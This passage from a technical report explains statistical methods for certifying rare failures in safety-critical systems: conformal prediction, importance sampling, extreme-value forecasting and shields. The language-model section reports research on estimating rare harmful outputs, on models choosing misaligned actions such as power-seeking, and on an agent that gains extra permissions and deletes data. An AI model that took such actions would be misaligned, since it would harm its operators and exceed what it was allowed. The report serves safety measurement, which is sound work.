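The last column is larger because the calibration set may be unusually easy. With 999,999 examples and α at one in a million, the margin is the largest score in the set. That margin is too small if all 999,999 scores fall below the value that only one overestimate in a million exceeds. The chance of this is (1 − α)ⁿ, or 37%. To reduce it to δ, engineers need enough examples that (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. This is also the condition for a zero-failure test, so the counts are the same as in the previous section.

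Conformal prediction does not reduce the amount of data that a claim about rare failures requires. Its advantage is that calibration finds the margin, so engineers do not have to guess one in advance, as they do for a zero-failure test.

The margin that conformal prediction finds may be too large to be useful. Suppose that once in 100,000 approaches the network fails to detect the obstacle and returns the distance to a building 300 m away. A million calibration approaches would include about ten such cases, so the margin for α = 10⁻⁶ would be over 200 m. A smaller margin would not achieve that error rate, because the network makes errors of that size more than once in a million approaches.

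The miss rate usually overstates the danger. If the network overestimates the distance by 5 m when the margin is 4.2 m, the prediction set excludes the true distance, but the vehicle starts braking 39.2 m from the obstacle and still stops 4.2 m short of it.

### One calibration set, many vehicles

The 99% coverage in the example is an average over new images and over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. But a manufacturer calibrates once and installs the resulting margin in every vehicle, so the whole fleet's coverage depends on a single calibration set. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution (exchangeability alone is not enough), the coverage from a particular calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only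 the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives poor coverage. In the example, the mean is 99%, but there is about a 46% chance that the 4.2 m margin gives less than 99% coverage.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) argues that this average has misled people in medicine. Researchers often advertise conformal prediction as valid for calibration sets of any size, but that is true only on average over repeated recalibration with fresh data, which hospitals are unlikely to do. The team trained a classifier to recognise nine types of tissue in images of the colon and calibrated it many times with a target coverage of 90%. With ten calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, close to the theoretical prediction of about 20%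 (0.85¹⁰). With 200 images, such shortfalls disappeared.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues report a similar problem with 100 examples and a 90% coverage target. About 46% of predictors fell below 90%, and about 10% fell below 86%. To fix this, they specify a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then use the Beta distribution to pick a higher-ranked score as the margin. For 90% coverage at 95% confidence, they take the 96th of 100 scores instead of the 91st. The vehicle's engineers would take the 995th of 999 instead of the 990th. The calculation is the Clopper–Pearson bound again, with the four scores above the margin counted as failures. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same distribution to calculate how many examples a given confidence requires when predicting which states a system can reach.

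The two critiques disagree about when this remedy is useful. Kladny and colleagues consider guarantees for a specific calibration set informative only when the set is very large, whereas Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues say that theirs remains relevant at any size. With ten images, Kladny and colleagues have the better case, because even the largest score supports only 74% coverage at 95% confidence, and a 90% claim needs at least 29 images. With 100 images, the remedy works but requires a somewhat wider margin. An error rate of one in a million requires the three million examples shown in the table.

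### Coverage for one image or one group

Passengers might want 99% coverage for the particular image in front of the camera. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that when inputs vary continuously, so that no image ever occurs twice, no method can usefully guarantee this without further assumptions. For any image x and any distance y, we can imagine a world identical to ours except that, once in a trillion approaches, image x appears with the obstacle at distance y. We could not tell the two worlds apart using any practical calibration set. A method that achieves coverage of 1 − α for every image in every world must include y in its set for x with probability at least 1 − α in the altered world, and so in ours too. Since y could be any distance, the set must be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α.

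Engineers can guarantee coverage for each group by dividing the calibration examples into predefined groups and calculating a separate margin for each. Every group then needs at least 1/α − 1 examples. If one approach in 10,000 involves a wheelchair user, guaranteeing a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ for wheelchair users requires at least 9,999 such encounters, which would take about 100 million approaches to collect. Staging the encounters on a test track would be much quicker, but the staged encounters would have to be exchangeable with real ones.

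The vehicle also has to select the right margin. If the camera system fails to recognise a wheelchair, the vehicle applies another group's margin. Applying the largest group margin to everyone avoids this problem but makes the vehicle brake earlier.

### Bounding harm instead of misses

A miss counts the same whether the vehicle stops slightly too close to the obstacle or hits it at full speed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to losses that vary in size, as long as a more cautious setting never increases the loss. For the vehicle, the loss L could be the impact speed divided by 20 m/s, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and the setting λ could be the margin. The engineers choose the smallest λ for which

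(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 stands for an imaginary example with the worst possible loss, in case the next approach is that bad. By exchangeability, the expected loss on the next approach is then at most α. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the procedure reduces to split conformal prediction.

One published example identifies polyps in images of the gut. A neural network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, and λ determines how many doubtful pixels to include. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing at most 10% of a polyp's pixels on average, the method missed a mean of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many splits must therefore have exceeded 10%, which the guarantee allows because it again averages over calibration sets.

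A bound on expected loss can also allow a rare disaster. A bound of 0.001 on the vehicle's loss limits the average impact speed to 0.02 m/s, but one crash at 20 m/s in every thousand approaches would meet it. The number of calibration examples, n, must still be at least 1/α − 1, because the imaginary example contributes 1/(n + 1) even if every calibration loss is zero.

Braking earlier prevents collisions with obstacles ahead but may cause more collisions from behind. When extra caution can increase the loss in this way, the expected loss under conformal risk control can exceed α by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) recovers a guarantee for stable procedures, roughly those whose result barely changes when one more example is added. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) recovers one when there are many calibration examples relative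 to the number of settings under consideration.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that also allows such losses and attaches a confidence level to the result. Engineers list candidate settings in advance. For each one, they calculate a p-value, which bounds the chance of seeing losses as low as those observed if the true risk were above α. They keep the settings whose p-values are small enough, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting they keep has a risk of at most α. The method needs independent examples, but it can limit several risks at once, such as front and rear collisions.

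Testing many settings makes a false pass more likely, so the method has to compensate. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of settings. With no losses in n examples, the p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ, as in a zero-failure test. At α = 10⁻⁶ and 95% confidence, 100 candidate margins would therefore require about 7.6 million approaches without a loss, instead of the 3 million needed for one. Engineers can avoid this increase by ordering the settings before looking at the calibration data, with the most promising first. They then test each setting at the full δ and stop at the first that fails.

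### Thirty images in a row

The vehicle makes more than one prediction per approach. The camera takes ten images a second, or 30 images while the vehicle travels from 100 m to 40 m from the obstacle. If the miss rate were 1% per image and misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. But images of the same obstacle resemble each other, so the misses are probably not independent, and the chance lies somewhere between 1% and 30%.

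Sharing one calibration set between predictions hardly improves the chance that every prediction set contains the true value. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that, for m independent predictions, this chance approaches (1 − α)ᵐ as the calibration set grows. Engineers who want at most a 1% chance of any miss in 30 images therefore have to set α to roughly 1/3,000 for each image, which requires about 3,000 calibration examples.

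Alternatively, they can score a whole approach by the largest overestimate among its 30 images. Each approach then counts as one example, and 999 approaches give a margin that holds for all 30 images in 99% of approaches. This guarantee covers only a single approach, though, and the vehicle in the first section meets 25,000 obstacles in its working life. Limiting the chance of any miss over that life to 1% requires α = 4 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, which takes about 2.5 million calibration approaches.

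### When the vehicle chooses what it sees

Snow, a new city or a dirty lens can make future images differ from the calibration set. Weighted versions of conformal prediction exist for cases where engineers know how the mix of inputs has changed. The problem is harder when the vehicle's own decisions cause the change.

Suppose the vehicle is merging into traffic and can choose among ten gaps. The network estimates the length of each, with a margin that covers 99% of gaps, and the planner picks the gap with the largest estimate. If all ten are the same length, the planner picks the one that the network overestimates most. That gap falls outside its margin whenever any of the ten does, which happens 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of the time. The margin therefore covers 99% of gaps in general but only about 90% of the gaps that the vehicle drives into.

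The engineers could calibrate only on the gaps the planner chooses, which works as long as the planner stays the same. But the resulting larger margin will make the planner refuse some gaps it used to accept. It will wait longer, meet different traffic and choose from different gaps, so the examples gathered under the old margin will no longer represent what it encounters. The engineers can collect new data and recalibrate until the margin settles, but the guarantee applies only to data collected under the planner they finally install.

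Engineers can at least test whether exchangeability has failed. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates describe a procedure that gives each new example a p-value p, the share of all scores so far that are at least as large as its own. The procedure starts a running product at 1 and multiplies it after each example by (1 − λp)/(1 − λ/2), where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so reaching 100 is strong evidence that they are not. However, no example can more than double the product, so reaching 100 takes at least seven high-scoring examples. A new hazard that appears once in a million approaches would be nearly impossible to detect this way.

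### Adjusting the margin on the road

Without exchangeability, *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains, no useful method can guarantee coverage for the next prediction. Methods for this setting aim for the right coverage on average over time instead. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, did this by adjusting the nominal miss rate after every prediction. A later variant adjusts the margin q directly:

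new q = q + η(miss − α),

where "miss" is 1 if the last set missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 0.01 and η = 1 m, each miss adds 0.99 m to the margin and each success subtracts 0.01 m. The margin stays level only if there is one miss for every 99 successes.

If scores always lie between 0 and B, the average miss rate over T predictions differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT). This holds for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chose. With errors of up to 50 m, the vehicle's miss rate over 10,000 approaches would be within 0.51 percentage points of 1%. Guaranteeing a very low rate again takes a long time. The difference is guaranteed to be below one in a million only after 51 million approaches, and no step size reduces that number below a million.

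The guarantee does not apply to any particular approach. If the margin is near zero when the vehicle drives into fog and the network starts overestimating by 50 m, about 50 consecutive misses can occur before the margin catches up. As *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) observes, the right long-run frequency does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time or informative sets. Even with independent data from an unchanging distribution, a fixed step size makes the coverage swing repeatedly between almost 0 and almost 1. Step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate prevent these swings if the scoring method also stabilises. In a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès bound coverage over shorter periods, but they must assume that it varies smoothly with the setting.

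The method is also an awkward fit for safety because it learns from misses, and its margin keeps shrinking until one occurs. It also needs the true value afterwards. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), which applies the method to a component that overrides unsafe actions, relies on observing that value after a delay, for example at the next step. A vehicle that stops near an obstacle can measure how far away it was, but it has no such measurement for an obstacle it passed without detecting. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) shows that the data contain no record of misses in cases where the true value is never revealed, so a long-run guarantee that includes those cases needs an extra assumption linking them to the revealed ones.

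Some recent work examines the drawbacks of stricter limits. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much a long-run requirement adds to the cumulative error of online prediction. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies how much larger the sets must become to meet limits that hold throughout use. It is motivated by the damage that an early run of misses can do before the average recovers, even if every prediction has exactly the intended miss rate. A 1% limit that applies from the first prediction onwards would allow no misses in the first 99. Without assumptions about the data, a predictor can be certain of meeting that limit only if it starts with sets that contain every possible distance.

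## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests

Testing and calibration both need roughly 1/ε examples or more to support a claim of ε, and measuring a small failure probability takes even more. If the vehicle's network fails on a share p of approaches, n random approaches contain about np failures, give or take √(np). The relative error of the measured rate is therefore about

1/√(np),

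which falls to 10% only once the tests contain 100 failures. For p = 10⁻⁶ that takes 100 million approaches. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, put the figure for p = 10⁻⁹ at about 10¹¹ runs. Nearly all of those runs are uneventful, so methods for rare events try to avoid them, either by making failures more common during testing or by extrapolating from cases that come close to failing.

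### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws test cases from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. Let π(x) be the probability of test case x in real use and q(x) its probability under the proposal. After n runs the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), where w(x) = π(x)/q(x)

and F is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The correction works because q cancels. The proposal produces x with probability q(x), so x contributes q(x) × π(x)/q(x) × F(x) to the expected value, which is π(x)F(x), just as in real use.

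Suppose one approach in 10,000 takes place in thick fog, and the network fails on 1% of those and on no others. Then p = 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶. The engineers simulate 20,000 approaches and put fog in half of them, so each foggy approach has a weight of 10⁻⁴/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁴. About 100 of the 10,000 foggy runs fail, and the estimate is 100 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶. Its relative error is about 10%, the same as that of an estimate from 100 million ordinary approaches.

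An ideal proposal would produce nothing but failures, each in proportion to its real frequency. Every run would then have a weight of exactly p, and a single run would give the answer, but nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p. For a realistic one, Yang and colleagues split the squared relative error into two parts:

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of test runs that fail, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different failures. In the fog example, r is 0.005, and χ² is zero because every failure has the same weight.

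### When the proposal misses a failure

Suppose the network has a second weakness that nobody knows about. It cannot detect a tanker lorry with a mirror finish, and one clear-weather approach in 100,000 involves such a lorry. The true failure probability is therefore 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The engineers' 10,000 clear-weather runs have about a 10% chance of including one of these lorries. The other 90% of the time, the engineers see the same 100 foggy failures as before and report a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, with a stated error of 10%. That estimate is too low by a factor of 11.

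If a lorry does appear, its weight is 2, so this one failure adds 2/20,000 = 10⁻⁴ and makes the estimate about nine times too high. The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many test campaigns, but its true relative error is about 290%. Running 20,000 ordinary approaches would have been better, with a relative error of about 210%. If the engineers had put fog in every run, the lorry would never have appeared, however many runs they did.

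Testers often check whether a few large weights dominate the result. In the 90% of campaigns without a lorry, all the failures have equal weights, so this check reveals no problem. Yang and colleagues warn that in their own method, too, failures that no run has sampled can make χ² arbitrarily large while the observed weights look normal.

### An upper bound instead of an estimate

It is possible to get a true upper bound from importance sampling. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share s of the runs from a targeted distribution and the rest from ordinary use. This mixture keeps every weight at or below W = 1/(1 − s). With confidence 1 − δ,

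p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results.

The last term remains even if no run fails. At 95% confidence, with half the runs targeted, it is about 17/n. A bound of 10⁻⁶ therefore takes at least 17 million runs, nearly six times as many as a zero-failure test. A sharper formula could reduce this to about six million, but no further, because half the runs are ordinary and it takes three million ordinary runs to rule out an unknown weakness like the lorry at that level. Importance sampling can therefore estimate a very small probability with few runs, but bounding one takes as many ordinary runs as a zero-failure test unless the engineers can prove that no failures lie outside the region they targeted.

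The method does help when failures are common enough to observe. Dietrich and colleagues simulated a million flights of a small drone that had to stay within a range of heights, and set δ at one in a million. Their upper bound on the failure probability was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from ordinary counting and a true value of about 0.0137. Both their experiments had failure probabilities near one in a hundred, so neither tested the method on very rare failures.

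### Errors in the simulator

Engineers can rarely stage 10,000 foggy approaches on a real road, so they usually simulate them. The assurance company DNV took part in the drone research. According to its *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the guarantee holds only if the simulator reflects the real system well enough and the operating distribution is right.

In a second experiment, Dietrich and colleagues took a set of starting speeds and distances from which a car braking at 8 m/s² should be able to avoid the car in front. When they simulated a car that brakes at only 3 m/s², about 0.8% of the starts ended in a collision. A simulator that still assumed 8 m/s² should produce no collisions, however many times engineers ran it.

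Mistakes about how often conditions occur are easier to correct than mistakes about what happens in them. If fog turns out to affect three approaches in 10,000 instead of one, the engineers can triple the weights on the foggy runs without repeating any. But if the simulated fog is too thin, the simulator may pass a network on approaches where it would actually fail. If this happens on a share d of real approaches, the real failure probability can exceed the simulated one by d. To show that d is below 10⁻⁶ by comparing the simulator with reality, the engineers would need about three million real approaches without a disagreement, and they used a simulator to avoid a test of that size. For very rare failures, they therefore have to rely on physical arguments for the simulator's accuracy, especially in the conditions where they expect trouble.

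### Searching for failures

To build a good proposal, engineers need some idea of where the failures are, which they often get by searching. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error from rewards) controls the simulated surroundings of the system under test. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement. It receives a large reward for causing a collision and a penalty for each improbable disturbance, so it learns to search for the most likely ways to make the system fail.

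Simulator errors matter less here than in estimation. Engineers can try to reproduce each collision on a test track, so a false alarm leads to one extra track test. They will still miss any failure that the simulator cannot produce.

A search does not provide an upper bound on p, however many failures it finds. Finding a collision caused by a sequence of disturbances with a probability of 10⁻¹² proves only that p is at least 10⁻¹², and there may be a million other routes to a collision. A search that finds no failures may have missed them. Dietrich and colleagues observe that common search methods usually cover only part of the space of failures.

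### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) used a single learned model both to find failures and to estimate how often they happen. They tested a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. They trained the model, a neural network, to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose.

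The team had too few failures to train the predictor on. The fully trained humanoid fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, and its entire training had taken 300,000. The team therefore used records of earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often.

To find a failure, the method draws many starting conditions at random and runs the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure probability, it uses importance sampling, choosing each starting condition in proportion to its ordinary frequency times the square root of its predicted risk. The square root gives the smallest error when the predictions are right and the same starting condition can lead to either success or failure.

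| Episodes needed | Ordinary testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| To find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| To estimate p to within a factor of three, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| To estimate p to within a factor of three, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five trained agents, and those for estimation are at 95% reliability. For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Estimation sped up much less because it has to sample every kind of failure, while the fastest possible search repeats the most dangerous start until the agent fails.

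The estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is inaccurate, as long as the predicted risk is above zero wherever the agent can fail. Multiplying every prediction by the same number has no effect, and moderate errors in the relative risks only make the method less efficient. But if the predicted risk is far too low for some starting conditions, Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method will often underestimate the failure probability.

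They had reasons to expect the predictor to overestimate risk instead. Predictors trained on weaker agents tend to do this, and the one for the humanoid also raised its predictions for unfamiliar starting conditions. As a further precaution, they suggest running ordinary tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using those results if they include several failures.

The best evidence that the method worked is a comparison with brute-force testing, in which the team ran 5 million ordinary episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid to measure the true failure rates. That was feasible at about one failure in 100,000, but would not be at one in a billion. The method also relies on the final agent failing in much the same ways as its predecessors, so it could miss a weakness that first appears late in training. It therefore produces an estimate, and getting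 a bound would require making some of the runs ordinary ones, with the drawback described above.

### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have since applied these ideas to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Testers can run the actual model instead of simulating it, but they still have to choose the inputs, and unrealistic inputs have much the same effect as an inaccurate simulator.

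Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the problem low-probability estimation. They fed eight kinds of random text, such as Python code and Spanish words, to three small models, which had one, two and four layers. For each pairing of model and text type, they picked 256 tokens whose probability of being the model's top-ranked output on a random input was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

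Two methods used importance sampling and looked for inputs that made the target token more likely. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, instead recorded the model's internal activations (the numbers it uses to calculate its final scores) and split each record into two parts that were uncorrelated across the sample. It then combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the target token. This is only valid if the two parts are independent, which a lack of correlation does not guarantee.

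Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by the recombination method. A simpler extrapolation, which assumed a bell curve, barely improved on guessing the same probability for every token. But many of the raw estimates were zero, which the scoring formula could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

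Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that allows estimates of zero and needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombination tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for those tokens.

They also tried multilevel splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, if one in ten sets of activations passes the first of six thresholds, and one in ten of those that pass each threshold also passes the next, the probability of passing all six is 10⁻⁶, even though no stage is rarer than one in ten. Splitting was best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but recombination did better when underestimates counted much more.

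A safety engineer would probably prefer recombination's errors to an estimate of zero. Recombination tended to overestimate on these eight kinds of text, but its estimates are not upper bounds, and it could underestimate on other kinds. Splitting has an equivalent of simulator error, because Parulekar and Liu sampled from a mathematical approximation to the model's activations. They traced some severe underestimates to the approximation's poor fit in the tails. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, since 4.3 billion runs contain only about four occurrences of an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

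Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that do not search for failures, because some failures may be impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input that produces a particular code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

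### Forecasting from the worst cases so far

A developer may care less about the average failure rate than about the worst request among the millions that users will send. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so even a request they usually refuse has some probability of getting a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this probability for each request in a small sample and uses the results to forecast the highest probability in a much larger one.

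Their method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. They convert each probability P to a score, −ln(−ln P), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how many requests it takes to see a score that high. They extend the line to make the forecast. Along this line, each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the probability's exponent by the same factor. For example, if the worst request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. Shrinking it by a quarter each time gives a forecast of 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the worst in 10,000 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 100,000.

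Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 requests per substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because computing it takes much less computation than computing the chance of any harmful answer.

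The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by an average of at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude. About a third of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to the whole sample instead of its tail, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

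They also forecast how likely a model was to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no instruction in the small sample had raised the probability to one half.

These forecasts have no error margins. The larger samples were at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones. Both came from the same source, so the experiments did not cover cases where users' requests change or attackers adapt their requests to the model.

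Extrapolation also assumes that the worst cases are more extreme versions of the bad ones already seen. Engineers could apply the same method to the vehicle by fitting a line to the ten largest overestimates of distance in a test. If those lay between 4 m and 6 m, the line might predict a largest error of 9 m in a million approaches. It would not predict the 200 m error from an undetected obstacle, because that failure has a different cause and the smaller errors may show no sign of it.

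### Sampling from an altered model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) present a method that uses less computation to measure the probabilities that such forecasts start from. They first asked five models the same 313 harmful questions many times. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose its most likely next word. When it answered each question 10,000 times, sampling its words at random from its predicted probabilities, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

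To avoid so many repetitions, they made a less safe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each by the ratio of its probabilities under the original model and the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

Harmless-looking changes of wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For one question to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², but for a paraphrase it was 1.5 × 10⁻³. The first estimate is less trustworthy than the second, because a check against 10,000 ordinary answers cannot confirm a probability much below 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also rely on another language model to judge which answers are harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a harmless model would appear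 to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

Yang and colleagues tested a similar method on much rarer events, with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, and penalised the copy for departing from the original more than necessary. Most of their events were simple, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in the output. They could check their estimates for these events without waiting for the token to appear, because a model calculates the probability of every token at every step. Averaging those probabilities over ordinary runs gave reference values accurate to about 1%.

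For single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation needed for retraining. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

The retraining needs a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event. If the event is a single token, its probability is enough. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest using the probability of the delete command, which is necessary for the failure but not sufficient. This would waste some samples on attempts that fail for lack of permission, but cause few other problems. A signal that misses some ways of deleting the data is more dangerous,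 because the retrained model may rarely use them and the estimate will then usually be too low.

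## Hard constraints and how they are enforced

Testing, calibration and rare-event methods can show that failures are uncommon, but no number of passed tests can show that a rule will hold at every step. Engineers enforce a hard constraint by building the system so that, under certain assumptions, it cannot take an action that breaks the rule.

### Penalties, averages and hard limits

Several weaker requirements look like hard constraints. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) warns against confusing these with hard constraints, because many learning methods limit only an average cost. In the table, g is positive whenever the system breaks the rule.

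| Requirement | In symbols | Violations it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty (soft constraint) | maximise expected reward − λ × violations | Any that earn enough reward |
| Limit on expected cost | expected total cost ≤ d | Many small ones or a few large ones |
| Limit on violation probability | Pr(g ≤ 0 at every step) ≥ 1 − ε | Any kind, on a share ε of runs |
| Hard constraint | g ≤ 0 at every step | None |

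Suppose the vehicle's planner gains one point for each second it saves and loses 1,000 points for a collision. It will choose a 1-in-2,000 chance of a collision to save one second, because the expected loss is only half a point. A larger penalty reduces the risk the planner will take to save a second, but it will still risk a collision if doing so saves enough time.

A limit on expected cost can permit a rare disaster, as the bound on average impact speed did, and it does not determine the probability of a violation. If the vehicle is allowed to be too close to an obstacle for an average of 0.01 seconds per approach, it could be too close for 0.1 seconds on one approach in ten, or for 10 seconds on one in a thousand. A violation is 100 times more likely in the first case. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit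 on expected cost and a limit on the probability of a violation are not equivalent, although a suitable choice of cost makes one imply the other. For example, if every approach with a violation has a cost of at least 1, the probability of a violation cannot exceed the average cost.

One controller can combine hard and soft constraints. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) presents a cruise control with a soft target for speed and a hard limit on the distance to the car in front. The controller may miss the speed target by any amount, though doing so incurs a penalty, but it must always keep within the distance limit.

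### Learning from well-behaved examples

A simpler idea is to train a network only on examples that obey the rule. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, tested this on two pretrained robot-control networks, π0.5 and Fast-WAM. A simulated two-armed robot had to lift a pot, place a shoe, hang up a mug and put down a cup. The researchers limited each joint's position to its range in the training demonstrations, so every demonstration obeyed the limits. They then trained the networks on those demonstrations and tested them under similar conditions.

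| Steps within the limits, average over four tasks | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Position limits | 51% | 23% |
| Position and speed limits | 48% | 20% |
| Either set of limits, enforced | 100% | 100% |

On the shoe task, Fast-WAM stayed within the position limits on only 6% of steps. This figure exaggerates the danger because the limits were very tight. Many were exactly zero, so a joint that strayed slightly below zero counted as a violation. But the result shows that a network can learn a task from compliant examples without learning where the limits are.

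Enforcing the limits caused little loss in task performance. The researchers added a layer that shortens any change to the planned movement if the change would cross a limit, and they kept the layer active during training. With position limits, π0.5 completed 80% of its tasks with the layer and 75% without it, while Fast-WAM completed 82% with the layer and 83% without it.

### Why forbidding collisions is not enough

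A robot can keep a joint within its position limits by never commanding a position outside them. To avoid collisions, a vehicle must act earlier, because by the time its next command would cause a collision, every other available command may cause one too.

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s on a wet road, where its brakes can slow it at only 5 m/s². It covers 10 × 0.5 = 5 m during the half-second delay and another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m while braking, so the rule has to trigger braking at least 15 m from the obstacle. At 14 m the vehicle has not hit anything, but a collision is already inevitable, and full braking would only reduce the impact speed to about 3 m/s.

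Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the rule now, from a safe set, which contains only states from which the system can go on obeying it forever. For the vehicle, with distance d and speed v, the largest safe set is

d ≥ 0.5v + v²/10.

This requires 5 m at 5 m/s and 50 m at 20 m/s. The safe set depends on how well the vehicle can brake as well as on the rule, so the same vehicle has a larger safe set on a dry road.

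A controller that checks the vehicle's position ten times a second also has to predict where the vehicle will be at the next check. At 10 m/s the vehicle travels 1 m between checks, so if it is 15.5 m away and keeps its speed, it will be 14.5 m away at the next check, which is outside the safe set because the limit at that speed is 15 m. The controller has to start braking at the last check before the vehicle comes within 15 m.

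### Computing a shield

A shield is a component that removes or replaces actions that would take the system out of its safe set. For a system with a limited number of states, a computer can find the largest safe set by elimination:

1. Start with every state that obeys the rule.
2. Delete each state from which no action is sure to lead to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

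Each deletion can make other states unsafe, so step 2 has to be repeated. The procedure always ends because the number of states is finite.

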